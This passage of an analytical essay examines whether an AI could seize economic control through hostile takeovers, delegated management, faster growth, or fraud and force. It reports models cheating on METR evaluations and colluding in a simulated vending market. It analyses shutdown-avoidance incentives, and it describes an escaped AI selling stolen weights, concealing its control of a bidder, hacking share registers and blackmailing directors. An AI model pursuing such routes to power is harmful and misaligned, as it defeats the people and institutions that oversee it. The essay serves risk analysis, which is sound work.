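According to Quinn, Delaware's bill was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and had not been introduced in the legislature. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor in October for documents about the bill.

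Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, by contrast, have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill, which would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). These bans may not apply to Bayern's LLC, because the company is the legal person and the AI only directs it. Bills introduced in the Ohio General Assembly and the Missouri House of Representatives, however, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers or directors.

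In 2026, then, the realistic bidder is a company whose human owners and directors rely on an AI. The company could make every move available to Northgate, but its owners and directors could refuse to continue.

### Where the money might come from

An AI that had escaped its developer's control would begin with little money, but it might have something valuable to sell. *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property* (Xu and Shulman, 2021) describes a hypothetical company, Alpha, that spends $1 trillion training Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most of the work people do. Alice copies itself onto the internet, including its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A competitor called Beta would pay a great deal for those weights.

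Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model would be worth one to three times its training cost. Beta's entry would halve the available profits, and Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a monopoly on the model | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Value once Beta competes with Alpha | $500 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Beta's share of the market | 10% | 50% |
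| Value of the weights to Beta | $50 billion | $750 billion |

Xu and Shulman put the top of the range at $1.5 trillion, but that would require Beta to capture the whole market. Their stated assumptions give $750 billion.

Warner's equity cost roughly $81 billion, at $31 a share for about 2.6 billion shares. Alice's weights would be worth less than $81 billion in the low case and about nine times that amount in the high case.

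These figures depend heavily on how much profit competition is assumed to remove. In the comments on Xu and Shulman's essay, Ben Pace argued that two competitors can undercut each other until prices fall close to costs, which would destroy much more than half of the profits. If competition removed 95% of them, the weights would be worth between $5 billion and $75 billion, less than Warner even in the high case. Xu replied that he had looked briefly for data on this and found none.

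The trillion-dollar training cost matters just as much. Under the original assumptions, a model that cost $10 billion to train would be worth between $500 million and $7.5 billion to a competitor. The top of that range would cover Air Products' $5.9 billion bid for Airgas, but not the price of most large companies.

Xu and Shulman defend the large sums by assuming that investors will see AGI coming. If a model that could transform the economy were nearly possible, investors would already have spent heavily on slightly weaker ones, and competition for chips and researchers would have raised the cost of training. The market for such models would then be a substantial part of the world's wealth. If investors are slow to recognise what AGI is worth, the argument supports a much smaller sum.

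Xu and Shulman estimate that Alpha would also start with between 100 and a million times Alice's resources. They compare Alice to an employee with $100 million who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The fund is 10,000 times richer, so the employee would need about 13 years to catch up even if their wealth doubled relative to the fund's every year. A commenter called Hoagy pointed out that this depends heavily on the growth rates. If the employee earned 10% a year and the fund 5%, catching up would take roughly 190 years.

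Xu and Shulman answer that the employee's money is the wrong measure. Someone who knows the fund's trading strategies may leave with closer to 10% of its value than 0.01%, and Alice similarly leaves with the most valuable part of Alpha's business. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because Alpha still has its own copy of the weights, the computers to run them, and the customers.

Other commenters rejected the comparison of resources altogether. Donald Hobson argued that a much poorer opponent can sabotage a rich company or steal from it, and Daniel Kokotajlo cited the conquistadors, who defeated far larger empires. Both may be right about conflict in general, but stolen money is less useful in a takeover. A tender offer must disclose the source of the bidder's funds, and Alpha could go to court to recover the money made with its stolen model.

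Hoagy also noted how quickly investment managers such as BlackRock had gathered trillions of dollars of other people's money. Their growth may be the more relevant precedent, because bidders rarely pay with their own money alone. Paramount's Gulf investors, for example, helped fund the Warner deal without receiving voting rights. But a bidder that relies on investors has to persuade them to invest.

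### What speed can and cannot shorten

An AI could probably do much of Northgate's preparation in hours, including reading Harrow's accounts, valuing the docks and drafting the offer. But a bid also needs decisions from lenders, lawyers, shareholders and regulators, and the law sets minimum periods for some of these decisions.

Suppose a contest involves L days of legal wait, O days of opponent's delay and W days of working time, with no overlap. A bidder that works s times as fast finishes in

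L + O + W/s days.

If L and O are 120 days each and W is 60, the contest takes 300 days. A bidder that works ten times as fast finishes in 246 days, and one that works a thousand times as fast finishes in just over 240. Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to describe the same limit on how much time a program saves when only part of it runs faster.

Persuading the opponents to give way in half the time would save 60 days, as much as the bidder would save by doing all its own work instantly. In Paramount's contest, halving the opponents' delays would have saved about 105 days, compared with six from doing all of Paramount's own work instantly.

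A more capable bidder might therefore gain more than one that is only faster. It could estimate more accurately what price a board would accept, or offer regulators a suitable concession at the start. It could also choose better targets. A company that elects its whole board every year and doesn't compete with the bidder's other businesses would take much less time to acquire than one with a staggered board and a difficult merger review.

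The people involved would still want to know who was behind the bid:

- Lenders need someone to repay them. The Delaware General Assembly's draft would help here, because an AIC's creditors could enforce its owner's duty to provide enough capital.
- Lawyers can do their work faster with an AI's help, but they may not knowingly help a client commit fraud. Bayern notes that a company run by software would need to know how to hire one if someone sued it, or it could lose by default.
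- Shareholders will compare the bidder's price and certainty of payment with those of its rivals. Warner's board doubted even the Ellison family trust's guarantee, so a bidder with no known backer would probably meet more doubt.
- Regulators sometimes judge the buyer itself, as euro-area bank supervisors do.

The bidder would also need human candidates for the board, who might turn against the bid as Air Products' nominees did.

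Some of these people will have their own AI. A shareholder's software could assess an offer overnight, and an agency could search a million documents in a day, so some opponents might act sooner. A target's AI could also find more grounds for a lawsuit. Statutory periods would stay the same unless the responsible regulator or legislature shortened them.

### One company is not an economy

Even a successful bid gives control of only one company. Suppose an AI-run bidder wants ten companies that cost $8 billion each, and every contest lasts 300 days. If it borrows against each company after buying it, it can use the same $8 billion for the next bid.

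| Schedule | Time to finish all ten | Most contests open at once | Money needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 3,000 days (8.2 years) | 1 | $8 billion |
| A new contest every 100 days | 1,200 days (3.3 years) | 3 | $24 billion |
| All together | 300 days | 10 | $80 billion |

Running the takeover contests at the same time saves far more time than working faster on each one. Even if an AI did its work instantly and cut each contest to 240 days, ten in a row would take 6.6 years. A human management team would struggle to run ten hostile bids at once, but an AI could assign copies of itself to each. The limits would then be money and other people's reactions.

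Ten simultaneous bids would cost about as much as Warner's equity did. Lenders would probably charge more to risk so much on one borrower, and one extra percentage point of interest on $80 billion would add $800 million a year. Shareholders might also demand higher prices once they realised the bidder wanted all ten companies.

Most of the bids would probably fail. Hostile first bidders won 34% of the time in Betton and colleagues' data, so a bidder would win three or four of ten contests on average. Winning ten would take about 29 contests, or 24 years if the bidder ran them one after another. If it ran ten contests at once, it would need $80 billion available even though it expected to spend about $27 billion, because a bidder must expect to have the money for every offer it announces.

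The bids would also be much easier to notice. Ten target boards would hire lawyers in the same month to investigate the same bidder, and the merger agencies would receive ten filings about it. If one target proved that the bidder had concealed who controlled it, the other nine could use the evidence almost immediately. The contests would therefore tend to fail together, much as one defect could affect all the entities in Zucca's analysis.

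A slower campaign attracts less attention at any one time but gives governments longer to respond. Germany took about four years to close the disclosure gap that Schaeffler had used. After four years, a bidder buying one company at a time would still have half of its ten contests left.

Even ten large companies are a small part of an economy. A bidder that won every time and bought ten companies every 300 days would take about 41 years to buy every company in the S&P 500. Repeated hostile bids are therefore an unlikely way to gain control of a whole economy, unless a few companies control something the rest depend on.

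The next table assumes a bidder whose own work takes no time.

| Move | What it requires | Delay that remains | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act through a company | A legal person; under the A-corp and AIC proposals, also an identified owner | Up to 60 days for approval under Delaware's draft; little for an ordinary company | The owners, legislators, courts |
| Raise the money | Lenders, investors or a buyer for the bidder's assets | As long as they take to decide | Lenders, investors, a former owner with a legal claim |
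| Buy a toehold | Shareholders willing to sell | About two months to reach 5% in the Harrow example | Shareholders who refuse; a board that adopts a poison pill |
| Make a hostile tender offer | Full disclosure and available funds | At least 20 business days | Shareholders, rival bidders, the SEC |
| Get government approval | Complete filings and no serious objection | 15 days for a simple cash offer; often many months | Merger agencies, other regulators, courts |
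| Remove a poison pill | The directors' consent or a court order | No fixed limit | The target's directors, courts |
| Replace the board | Human candidates and other shareholders' votes | About 3 months at best for a whole board; 15 for a staggered one | Shareholders; the new directors, who may reject the bid |
| Merge with the target | A willing board, or 90% of the shares | Little with a willing board; up to three years if Delaware's ban applies | The target's board, other shareholders |
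| Repeat across ten companies | $8 billion to $80 billion available at once | 240 days together or 6.6 years in sequence, if each contest has 60 days of working time | Everyone above, and legislators who notice the pattern |

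## What the waiting implies about an AI's planning horizon

Even an AI that worked instantly would spend months on a hostile bid. Such a delay would deter an AI that cared little about results so far in the future. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Gaining control of a company takes months or years.
2. An agent pursues such a plan only if it values outcomes that far ahead.
3. So an AI with a shorter planning horizon would not attempt it.

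The first premise holds for most lawful hostile bids for listed companies, but it fails for badly designed software organisations such as Beanstalk and may fail for an AI that is willing to steal or threaten.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists something close to the second premise as one condition for an AI to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its developers did not intend. The AI must care about consequences far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time.

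Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) applies this to an AI that cares only about its reward within one training episode, the period over which its developers score its behaviour. If a takeover needs six months and the episode is shorter, the AI has no reason to join in. It might report other AIs planning a takeover if that earned it more reward. By the same reasoning, the AI would need an episode of at least ten months to gain anything from a contest like Paramount's.

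### What a delayed payoff is worth

An agent may care about the distant future, but less than it cares about the present. If a payoff loses a fraction d of its value for each month of delay, a payoff of V in n months is worth V(1 − d)ⁿ today. The table uses a discount of 5% a month.

| Delay | Comparable contest | Present value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | A British bid that uses the full timetable | 81 |
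| 10 months | Paramount's purchase of Warner | 60 |
| 22 months | Winning two elections at Harrow, if it has a staggered board | 32 |
| 29 months | UniCredit's contest for Commerzbank, up to the February 2027 meeting | 23 |

Suppose a bid costs 20 at the start and has a 34% chance of winning 100, the success rate of hostile first bidders in the American data. With a four-month delay, the expected payoff is worth 28, so the bid is worthwhile. At ten months it is worth just over 20, and at 22 months only 11. This bidder should refuse any contest it expects to last longer than about ten months.

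A larger payoff would justify a longer wait. At the same discount, a guaranteed payoff of a million times the cost would be worth waiting 22 years for. An AI with a steep discount could therefore reject a bid for a dock company but still plan to take control of something far more valuable. But the 41-year campaign to buy the whole S&P 500 would have to return about 90 billion times its cost to be worthwhile, if the payoff came only at the end.

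Impatience can also change which kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines power mathematically, as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of possible goals. In one of its examples, an agent that cares only about the next step gains the most power by moving to wherever it will have the most immediate options, while a very patient agent gains more by taking a different path. A short-sighted AI might therefore seize whatever helped it immediately, even if it would never wait out a proxy fight.

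A short-sighted AI might also keep power for less time. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they have finished with it. Economic control requires keeping a company after buying it, so how long the AI would hold on to power matters as much as the length of the bid.

### The risk of replacement

The 5% could instead be the chance each month that the AI's developer shuts it down or replaces it. The AI would then have an 81% chance of lasting four months, a 60% chance of lasting ten and a 32% chance of lasting 22. On average it would last 20 months.

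Developers release new models much more often than that. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). If an AI lasted two and a half months on average, its monthly risk would be 40%. Its chance of lasting ten months would be 0.6%, and its chance of lasting 22 months would be about one in 76,000. These odds are too pessimistic for many models, because a developer can keep an old model running after releasing a new one.

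A risk of shutdown differs from a lack of interest in the future because the AI may be able to avoid shutdown or plan around it. An AI that wanted a distant result would have a reason to avoid replacement, to hurry, or to arrange for someone else to finish the job. The risk also applies to honest alternatives to a takeover. If a takeover and ordinary work would both take ten months to produce results, a high chance of shutdown makes both less attractive than whatever produces results soonest, but doesn't favour one over the other.

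The risk matters even less if the AI cares about a result but not about achieving it itself. Such an AI could start a campaign that it expected a later model to complete.

### Steps that pay for themselves

An agent doesn't need to look far ahead if every step of a plan brings its own reward. A toehold can make money even if the bid fails, so an AI that only wanted a quick profit might buy one. It could then find that the next step was profitable too, and gain control without having planned to.

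For this to work, each step has to be better than stopping. Suppose Northgate has bought 560,000 Harrow shares at $10, and the price jumps to $12 when it discloses them. If it can sell at that price, it makes $1.12 million. To continue, it must spend $2 million on a bid that might fail. An agent that looks only one step ahead would sell the toehold it bought to start the takeover and abandon the bid.

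Later steps are even harder to justify on their own. A tender offer that fails leaves the bidder with legal and banking fees. Winning only the first election at a company with a staggered board doesn't bring control, as Air Products found at Airgas. Most of these costs are worth paying only if the bidder eventually wins control.

A series of takeovers is different, because each company can start earning profits for its new owner as soon as it changes hands. In the example of ten companies bought one after another, the campaign takes 8.2 years, but the bidder waits only 300 days for each reward. An AI with a horizon of about a year could therefore end up owning all ten. Its horizon only has to cover the longest wait between rewards, which can be much shorter than the campaign. This weakens the argument that waiting limits how much control an AI might accumulate, but a single contested bid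 would still require months of patience.

### Plans that outlast their planners

UniCredit's interest in Commerzbank began under an earlier chief executive, and Andrea Orcel took up the pursuit years later. Neither had to run the project from start to finish, because UniCredit kept its money, staff and strategic interest when its leader changed. Most of the people working on the bid were paid salaries, so they didn't need to care about the final result.

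A long plan by an AI could survive in similar ways:

- Written plans would let a new copy continue the work. A copy might fail to read them, though, or misunderstand why an earlier one made a decision.
- Successor models might have similar goals. But a developer can change how it trains the next model, and Carlsmith points out that even copies of the same model might be selfish, each wanting power for itself.
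- A company could hold the shares, pay the lawyers and reward short-sighted AI agents for each completed task. Its human owners could also cancel the project.

Even if each handover is reliable, the risk of losing the plan becomes substantial over several handovers. If a new model takes over every two and a half months and each handover has a 90% chance of preserving the plan, the plan has a 66% chance of surviving 10 months (four handovers) and a 43% chance of surviving 20 months (eight handovers). Humans who checked the plan at each handover could improve these odds, or end the plan on purpose.

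If one AI can hand its work over to the next, an organisation can pursue a long-term plan even when each AI it uses has a short planning horizon. But something still has to choose the distant goal and keep rewarding progress towards it. If the owners do this, the AIs are helping them gain control, which is a different danger from an AI seeking control for itself.

### When seeking power is worthwhile

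Carlsmith's other conditions explain why a patient AI might still decide not to try. It must be able to make plans and carry them out consistently, and it must consider seeking power as an option. It must also judge that this option is better than its best alternative. Apart from the chance of success, Carlsmith's comparison depends on four things:

- satisfaction, or how good the AI finds its best option that does not involve going rogue;
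- ambition, or how much it values the power it would gain;
- inhibition, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do;
- failure aversion, or how much it dislikes trying and failing.

If p is the chance of success and S, A, I and F stand for the four factors, going rogue is worthwhile when

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S.

Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has about an even chance of getting away with it and would have to spend her life on the run. Suppose she values that life at 6, minus 1 for the lying and stealing, so success is worth 5 to her. Failure is worth -4 and her present job is worth 2. At even odds, the theft is worth 0.5, so she keeps her job. If her chance of success rose to 90%, the theft would be worth 4.1 and she would do it.

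A long contest lowers the expected value of a bid by reducing p, the chance of success. Suppose an AI with no inhibitions values success at 100, failure at -50 and its best alternative at 20. Its chance of success starts at 90% and falls by a twentieth each month as opponents investigate the bidder and strengthen their defences.

| Length of contest | Chance of success | Value of trying | Better than the alternative? |
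|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 90% | 85 | Yes |
| 4 months | 73% | 60 | Yes |
| 10 months | 54% | 31 | Yes |
| 22 months | 29% | −6 | No |

The AI should not attempt a takeover if it expects the contest to last more than about 13 months. This calculation includes no discount for time, so even an AI that cared as much about the distant future as about today would not attempt longer contests.

The consequences of a failed bid depend on what the AI has to hide. A company that openly uses AI to plan a lawful bid loses little more than its fees if shareholders refuse. An AI that secretly controlled the bidder might be shut down once anyone found out, and a public contest gives regulators, lenders and the target's lawyers months to discover the AI's role.

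Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, argues that the classic case for worrying about AI takeover avoids most of these trade-offs because it assumes an AI powerful enough to take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could choose a route that did not conflict with its inhibitions, so even a slight preference for power might be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith considers this kind of advantage "disturbingly plausible" if AI improves extremely quickly, but not inevitable. An AI with this advantage would not need a tender offer to gain economic control.

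Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that even if power would help an agent achieve many goals, that doesn't show the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AIs would disempower humanity, one would have to show that they want power enough to accept that outcome.

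Thorstad supports this partly with GPT-4o's answers. When the model was told that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had the tools to act. The broader point is sound, but it applies less to taking over a single company than to taking over the world. An AI with orders to expand a business might consider buying a competitor acceptable, since companies do this routinely.

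### How long AI agents can keep working

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's "time horizon" as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the AI has a given chance of completing. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes. The term is easily confused with "planning horizon", but a time horizon doesn't measure whether the AI cares what happens next week.

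By early 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too short to measure the newest models well. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the 50% time horizon rose from about five hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more. In June, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

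The trend is more certain than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks and found that the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

METR published new measurements in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models remained weaker where success depended on judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of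 the tests useful.

AIs may also perform worse at work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimated METR horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on a broader index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but such a large gap is hard to dismiss.

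These measurements don't fit a takeover well. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and much of a bid is short jobs, such as drafting a filing, that different agents could do. The difficult parts are making a few judgements, such as what price a board will accept, and remembering the plan through weeks when nothing happens. The finding about judgement is therefore more relevant to a bid than the number of hours.

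### Running a business for months

Tests of running a business come closer to the demands of a long campaign. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an AI agent manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and dealing with unreliable suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average final balance of three models in a competitive version, at $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. The models could keep a simple business going for a long time, but a simulated year involves no real waiting and far fewer surprises than a real one.

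Andon Labs, the start-up that designed the test, also runs real businesses with AI. The project grew from one machine into shops and cafés within about a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Barmann (2026) reports in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that Andon Market, the shop that Luna manages, opened in April 2026.

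By August one of the shop's employees had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy that covered this but forgot it, and needed a reminder before it acted. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out. The episode also showed how much difficulty AI agents have acting without a prompt. An agent with these weaknesses could easily miss a nomination deadline that fell months after it made its plan. In September the shop was still losing money, according to *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026).

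Newer models did no better at starting businesses from scratch. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each launched five real businesses. Every business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
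| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model with the smallest losses sold nothing. But most human founders would also struggle to make a profit within 77 hours, so the test is poor evidence of what these models could do in a year.

### Being able to wait and wanting the result

All these tests measure whether an AI can carry out a long task that someone gives it. An AI could run a vending business for a simulated year because it was instructed to, without caring what happened to the business afterwards. An AI might also care a great deal about the distant future but be too forgetful to do much about it.

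Ability is improving quickly, so it is unlikely to remain much of a barrier. Whether AIs will also have long planning horizons depends partly on what people ask them to do. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AIs that care about the unlimited future and thinks many useful tasks are short. But some customers will want an AI to manage their retirement savings, or to help a company grow over the next five years, which is about twice the length of UniCredit's contest for Commerzbank.

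An AI could also develop a longer horizon than its designers intended. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI trained to be harmless that comes to care about preventing harm in the distant future. Its developers might give it only week-long tasks and notice nothing unusual, because its concern for the distant future need not affect how it does those tasks.

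## Reaching economic control without a takeover bid

An AI might gain economic control without buying a company or defeating its board. Owners could let it make decisions because it does so better or more cheaply than human managers. A company that relied on an AI could outgrow its competitors. The AI could also gain control through fraud or threats. These possibilities are the most serious objection to using takeovers as a model, because takeover rules would not delay an AI that gained control in these ways.

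### Owners who hand over decisions

Suppose Harrow's managers let an AI schedule the cranes. It does this well, so they also let it set prices, then choose suppliers, then draft the yearly investment plan. Five years later the directors still approve the plan, but nobody at Harrow could write a different one. The AI owns no shares, so it never passes a disclosure threshold and has no stake for the poison pill to dilute.

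Company law already allows most of this. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that the law encourages owners to delegate to managers, who can respond to unforeseen events. When a machine can calculate the best decision, a manager's judgement is worth less, and owners can instruct the machine instead.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many such choices could add up to "gradual disempowerment", a loss of human influence that doesn't require any AI to seek power. On the economy, they argue that companies serve people partly because companies need them. Workers can quit or strike, and they influence what companies produce by spending their wages. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose much of this influence. Competition would also push companies to delegate decisions to AI. If Harrow's managers took a day to approve each price while a competing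 port's AI quoted one in seconds, Harrow would lose customers until it let an AI quote prices too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own the companies. If AIs earned no wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earned wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. This would probably lead to extreme inequality among humans, with a few of them still in control. People would also have time to notice a gradual problem and respond.

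The point about profits is convincing, but Harrow's shareholders could grow rich from the docks and still lose control of them, because they no longer knew how to direct them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how even owners might lose their influence. In its scenario, about 20 AI developers compete for customers, many of whom prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. People who insist on truthful advice become a shrinking minority. The scenario assumes that the AIs are somewhat misaligned, meaning their goals differ somewhat from what people want.

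Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People who expected to lose their jobs or influence might organise against AI long before it controlled much. Arbel and colleagues reply that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, even if AI-run companies held much of the economy. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on people acting while governments can still manage without the AI.

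In a takeover, the bidder has to wait for control, but after delegating to an AI, Harrow's owners would be the ones waiting to get it back. The board could withdraw the AI's authority at one meeting, but if training new planners took eight months, Harrow would depend on the AI for most of that time. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a warning that the more routine work people delegate, the less well they cope when an AI makes a mistake in an unusual situation. It describes deliberately returning some tasks to people as one way to maintain their skills.

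### Delegated management and voting in 2026

By 2026, companies had delegated many tasks to AI, but few of their most important decisions. *Context Engineering* cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 senior managers and executives in 24 countries. About 75% of companies planned to use AI agents within two years, but only 21% had mature arrangements for governing them. Luna already chose which goods to buy for Andon Market, though one small shop is weak evidence about purchasing in general.

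Banks were more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) found that they rarely delegated fully to AI at the highest level, where someone has to take responsibility for a decision. It recommends delegating more only when people can check and reverse the result and limit the possible damage. Strong test results may not justify handing over investments either. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) reports that AI agents beat a standard mix of shares and bonds every time, but the researchers could not rule out that the agents had in effect cheated.

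Shareholder voting is a closer parallel to a takeover, because voting advisers already influence companies they don't own. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026), Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment managers, complained that a few advisory firms could sway managers without buying any shares.

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business replaced the outside advisers it used for votes at American companies with an AI tool called Proxy IQ. JPMorgan confirmed the change in a memo. ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform* is based on the memo, and The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes With Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* quotes it.

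The change gives AI less control than the headlines might suggest, because people still appear to have the final say. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Proxy IQ helps manage the voting, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* notes that large investors often overrode their advisers before the change. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, worries more that JPMorgan itself may become a new gatekeeper of votes.

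Daly encouraged other investment managers to consider using AI for voting advice, as long as they supervised its output. But Daly said that AI that can carry out its own recommendations should not replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

If many investors used the same AI, it could influence far more votes than any one of them owned. Suppose 40 funds each hold 1% of Harrow and follow one model's advice. The model would steer the votes on 40% of the shares, enough to decide an election in which 70% of the shares voted, though each fund would stay well below the 5% disclosure threshold. ESG Dive reports that the president ordered the SEC to examine whether voting advisers should count as a "group". If the SEC decided they should, disclosure rules might cover some shared advice as well as shared ownership.

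Some shareholders can now delegate their votes without any AI. In September 2026, SEC staff cleared the way for companies to accept standing instructions from individual investors to vote with the board (Hunter 2026, *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode*). Individuals vote about 30% of their shares, compared with 77% for institutions. If individuals owned 30% of Harrow and voted at that rate, their unvoted shares would make up 21% of the company. If the holders of a third of those unvoted shares joined such a programme, Harrow's board would gain about a tenth of the votes cast.

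Companies made little use of these programmes in 2026. If the programmes spread, Northgate would find it harder to defeat Harrow's board, but an AI that already advised the board would hold its influence more securely.

### Growing instead of buying

Northgate could also build its own port near Harrow, use an AI to cut its costs and take Harrow's customers. Harrow's directors would have no bid to reject. Each new customer would bring in money, so the AI wouldn't need to plan ahead for the whole campaign.

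*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) suggests that computing power and AI systems might outgrow today's forms of capital, as industrial capital outgrew land during the Industrial Revolution. Landowning aristocrats had most of the wealth and political power when it began, but lost their dominance over the next 100 to 200 years, in many countries peacefully. Industrialists didn't need to take their land, because factories earned much higher returns.

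How long this would take depends mainly on the difference in returns. If a company starts with a fraction s of all capital and reinvests everything it earns at a yearly return r, while everyone else reinvests at q, it will own half of all capital after

ln((1 − s)/s) / ln((1 + r)/(1 + q)) years.

The table assumes that the company starts with 0.1% of all capital and that everyone else earns 5%.

| Company's yearly return | Time until it owns half of all capital |
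|---|---|
| 10% | 148 years |
| 30% | 32 years |
| 100% | 11 years |

At a 30% return, growth would take less time than the 41-year campaign to buy the S&P 500. But a company would struggle to keep earning 30% as it grew, because it would run out of its most profitable opportunities. It would also need customers who preferred it to its competitors, and lenders if its profits could not pay for expansion.

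Physical construction may be the hardest limit to avoid. Building a new port requires land, permits, dredging and cranes, and could easily take longer than the 300-day contest in the earlier examples. Buying Harrow would give Northgate docks that already work. A software company can grow much faster, but it still depends on data centres and power stations that someone has to build.

A company that grows without a merger avoids the waiting period for merger review. Competition agencies can still sue a dominant company that abuses its position, but by then it may already control the market. Competitors can also respond immediately. If Harrow adopted the same AI as Northgate, Northgate would lose its advantage, but one model would then run both ports.

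Faster growth doesn't make the AI an owner. The industrialists owned their factories, but an AI-run company would normally still have human owners, who could take out the profits or change how it was run. Growth gives the AI control only to the extent that these owners let it make decisions. *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes one way ownership could shift among humans without takeovers. It cites Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could afford better managers. AI managers might widen such gaps if they are expensive and narrow them if they are cheap.

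### Taking control by fraud or force

An AI willing to break the law could avoid most of the delays in a takeover. It might hack Harrow's share register to list Northgate as the owner of 60% of the shares, or blackmail five of the nine directors into removing the poison pill. Neither method would require a 20-day offer or a merger-control filing.

Keeping control would be much harder. Brokers and banks have their own records of who bought which shares, so the real owners could prove what had happened. A court could order Harrow to correct the register, and banks could freeze the money Northgate had taken out. The directors could go to the police and ask a court to cancel what they had agreed to under threat. Even on a blockchain, most of what thieves stole from the currency exchange Cetus was frozen.

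Some losses from crime are permanent, because a court may be unable to recover money that has passed through many countries and can't make competitors forget a trade secret. Crime is therefore better suited to an AI that wants to take something quickly than to one that wants to run docks for years. If a fraud had a 5% chance of discovery each month, it would have a 54% chance of surviving one year but only a 5% chance of surviving five.

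Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that force also gives people a reason to fight back. They might shut the AI down, use other AIs against it or form alliances with its rivals. Trade could give an AI what it wanted at less risk, and people who benefited would have less reason to attack it. Bales doesn't claim trade is always safer, and notes that an AI could also use economic pressure to gain power over people.

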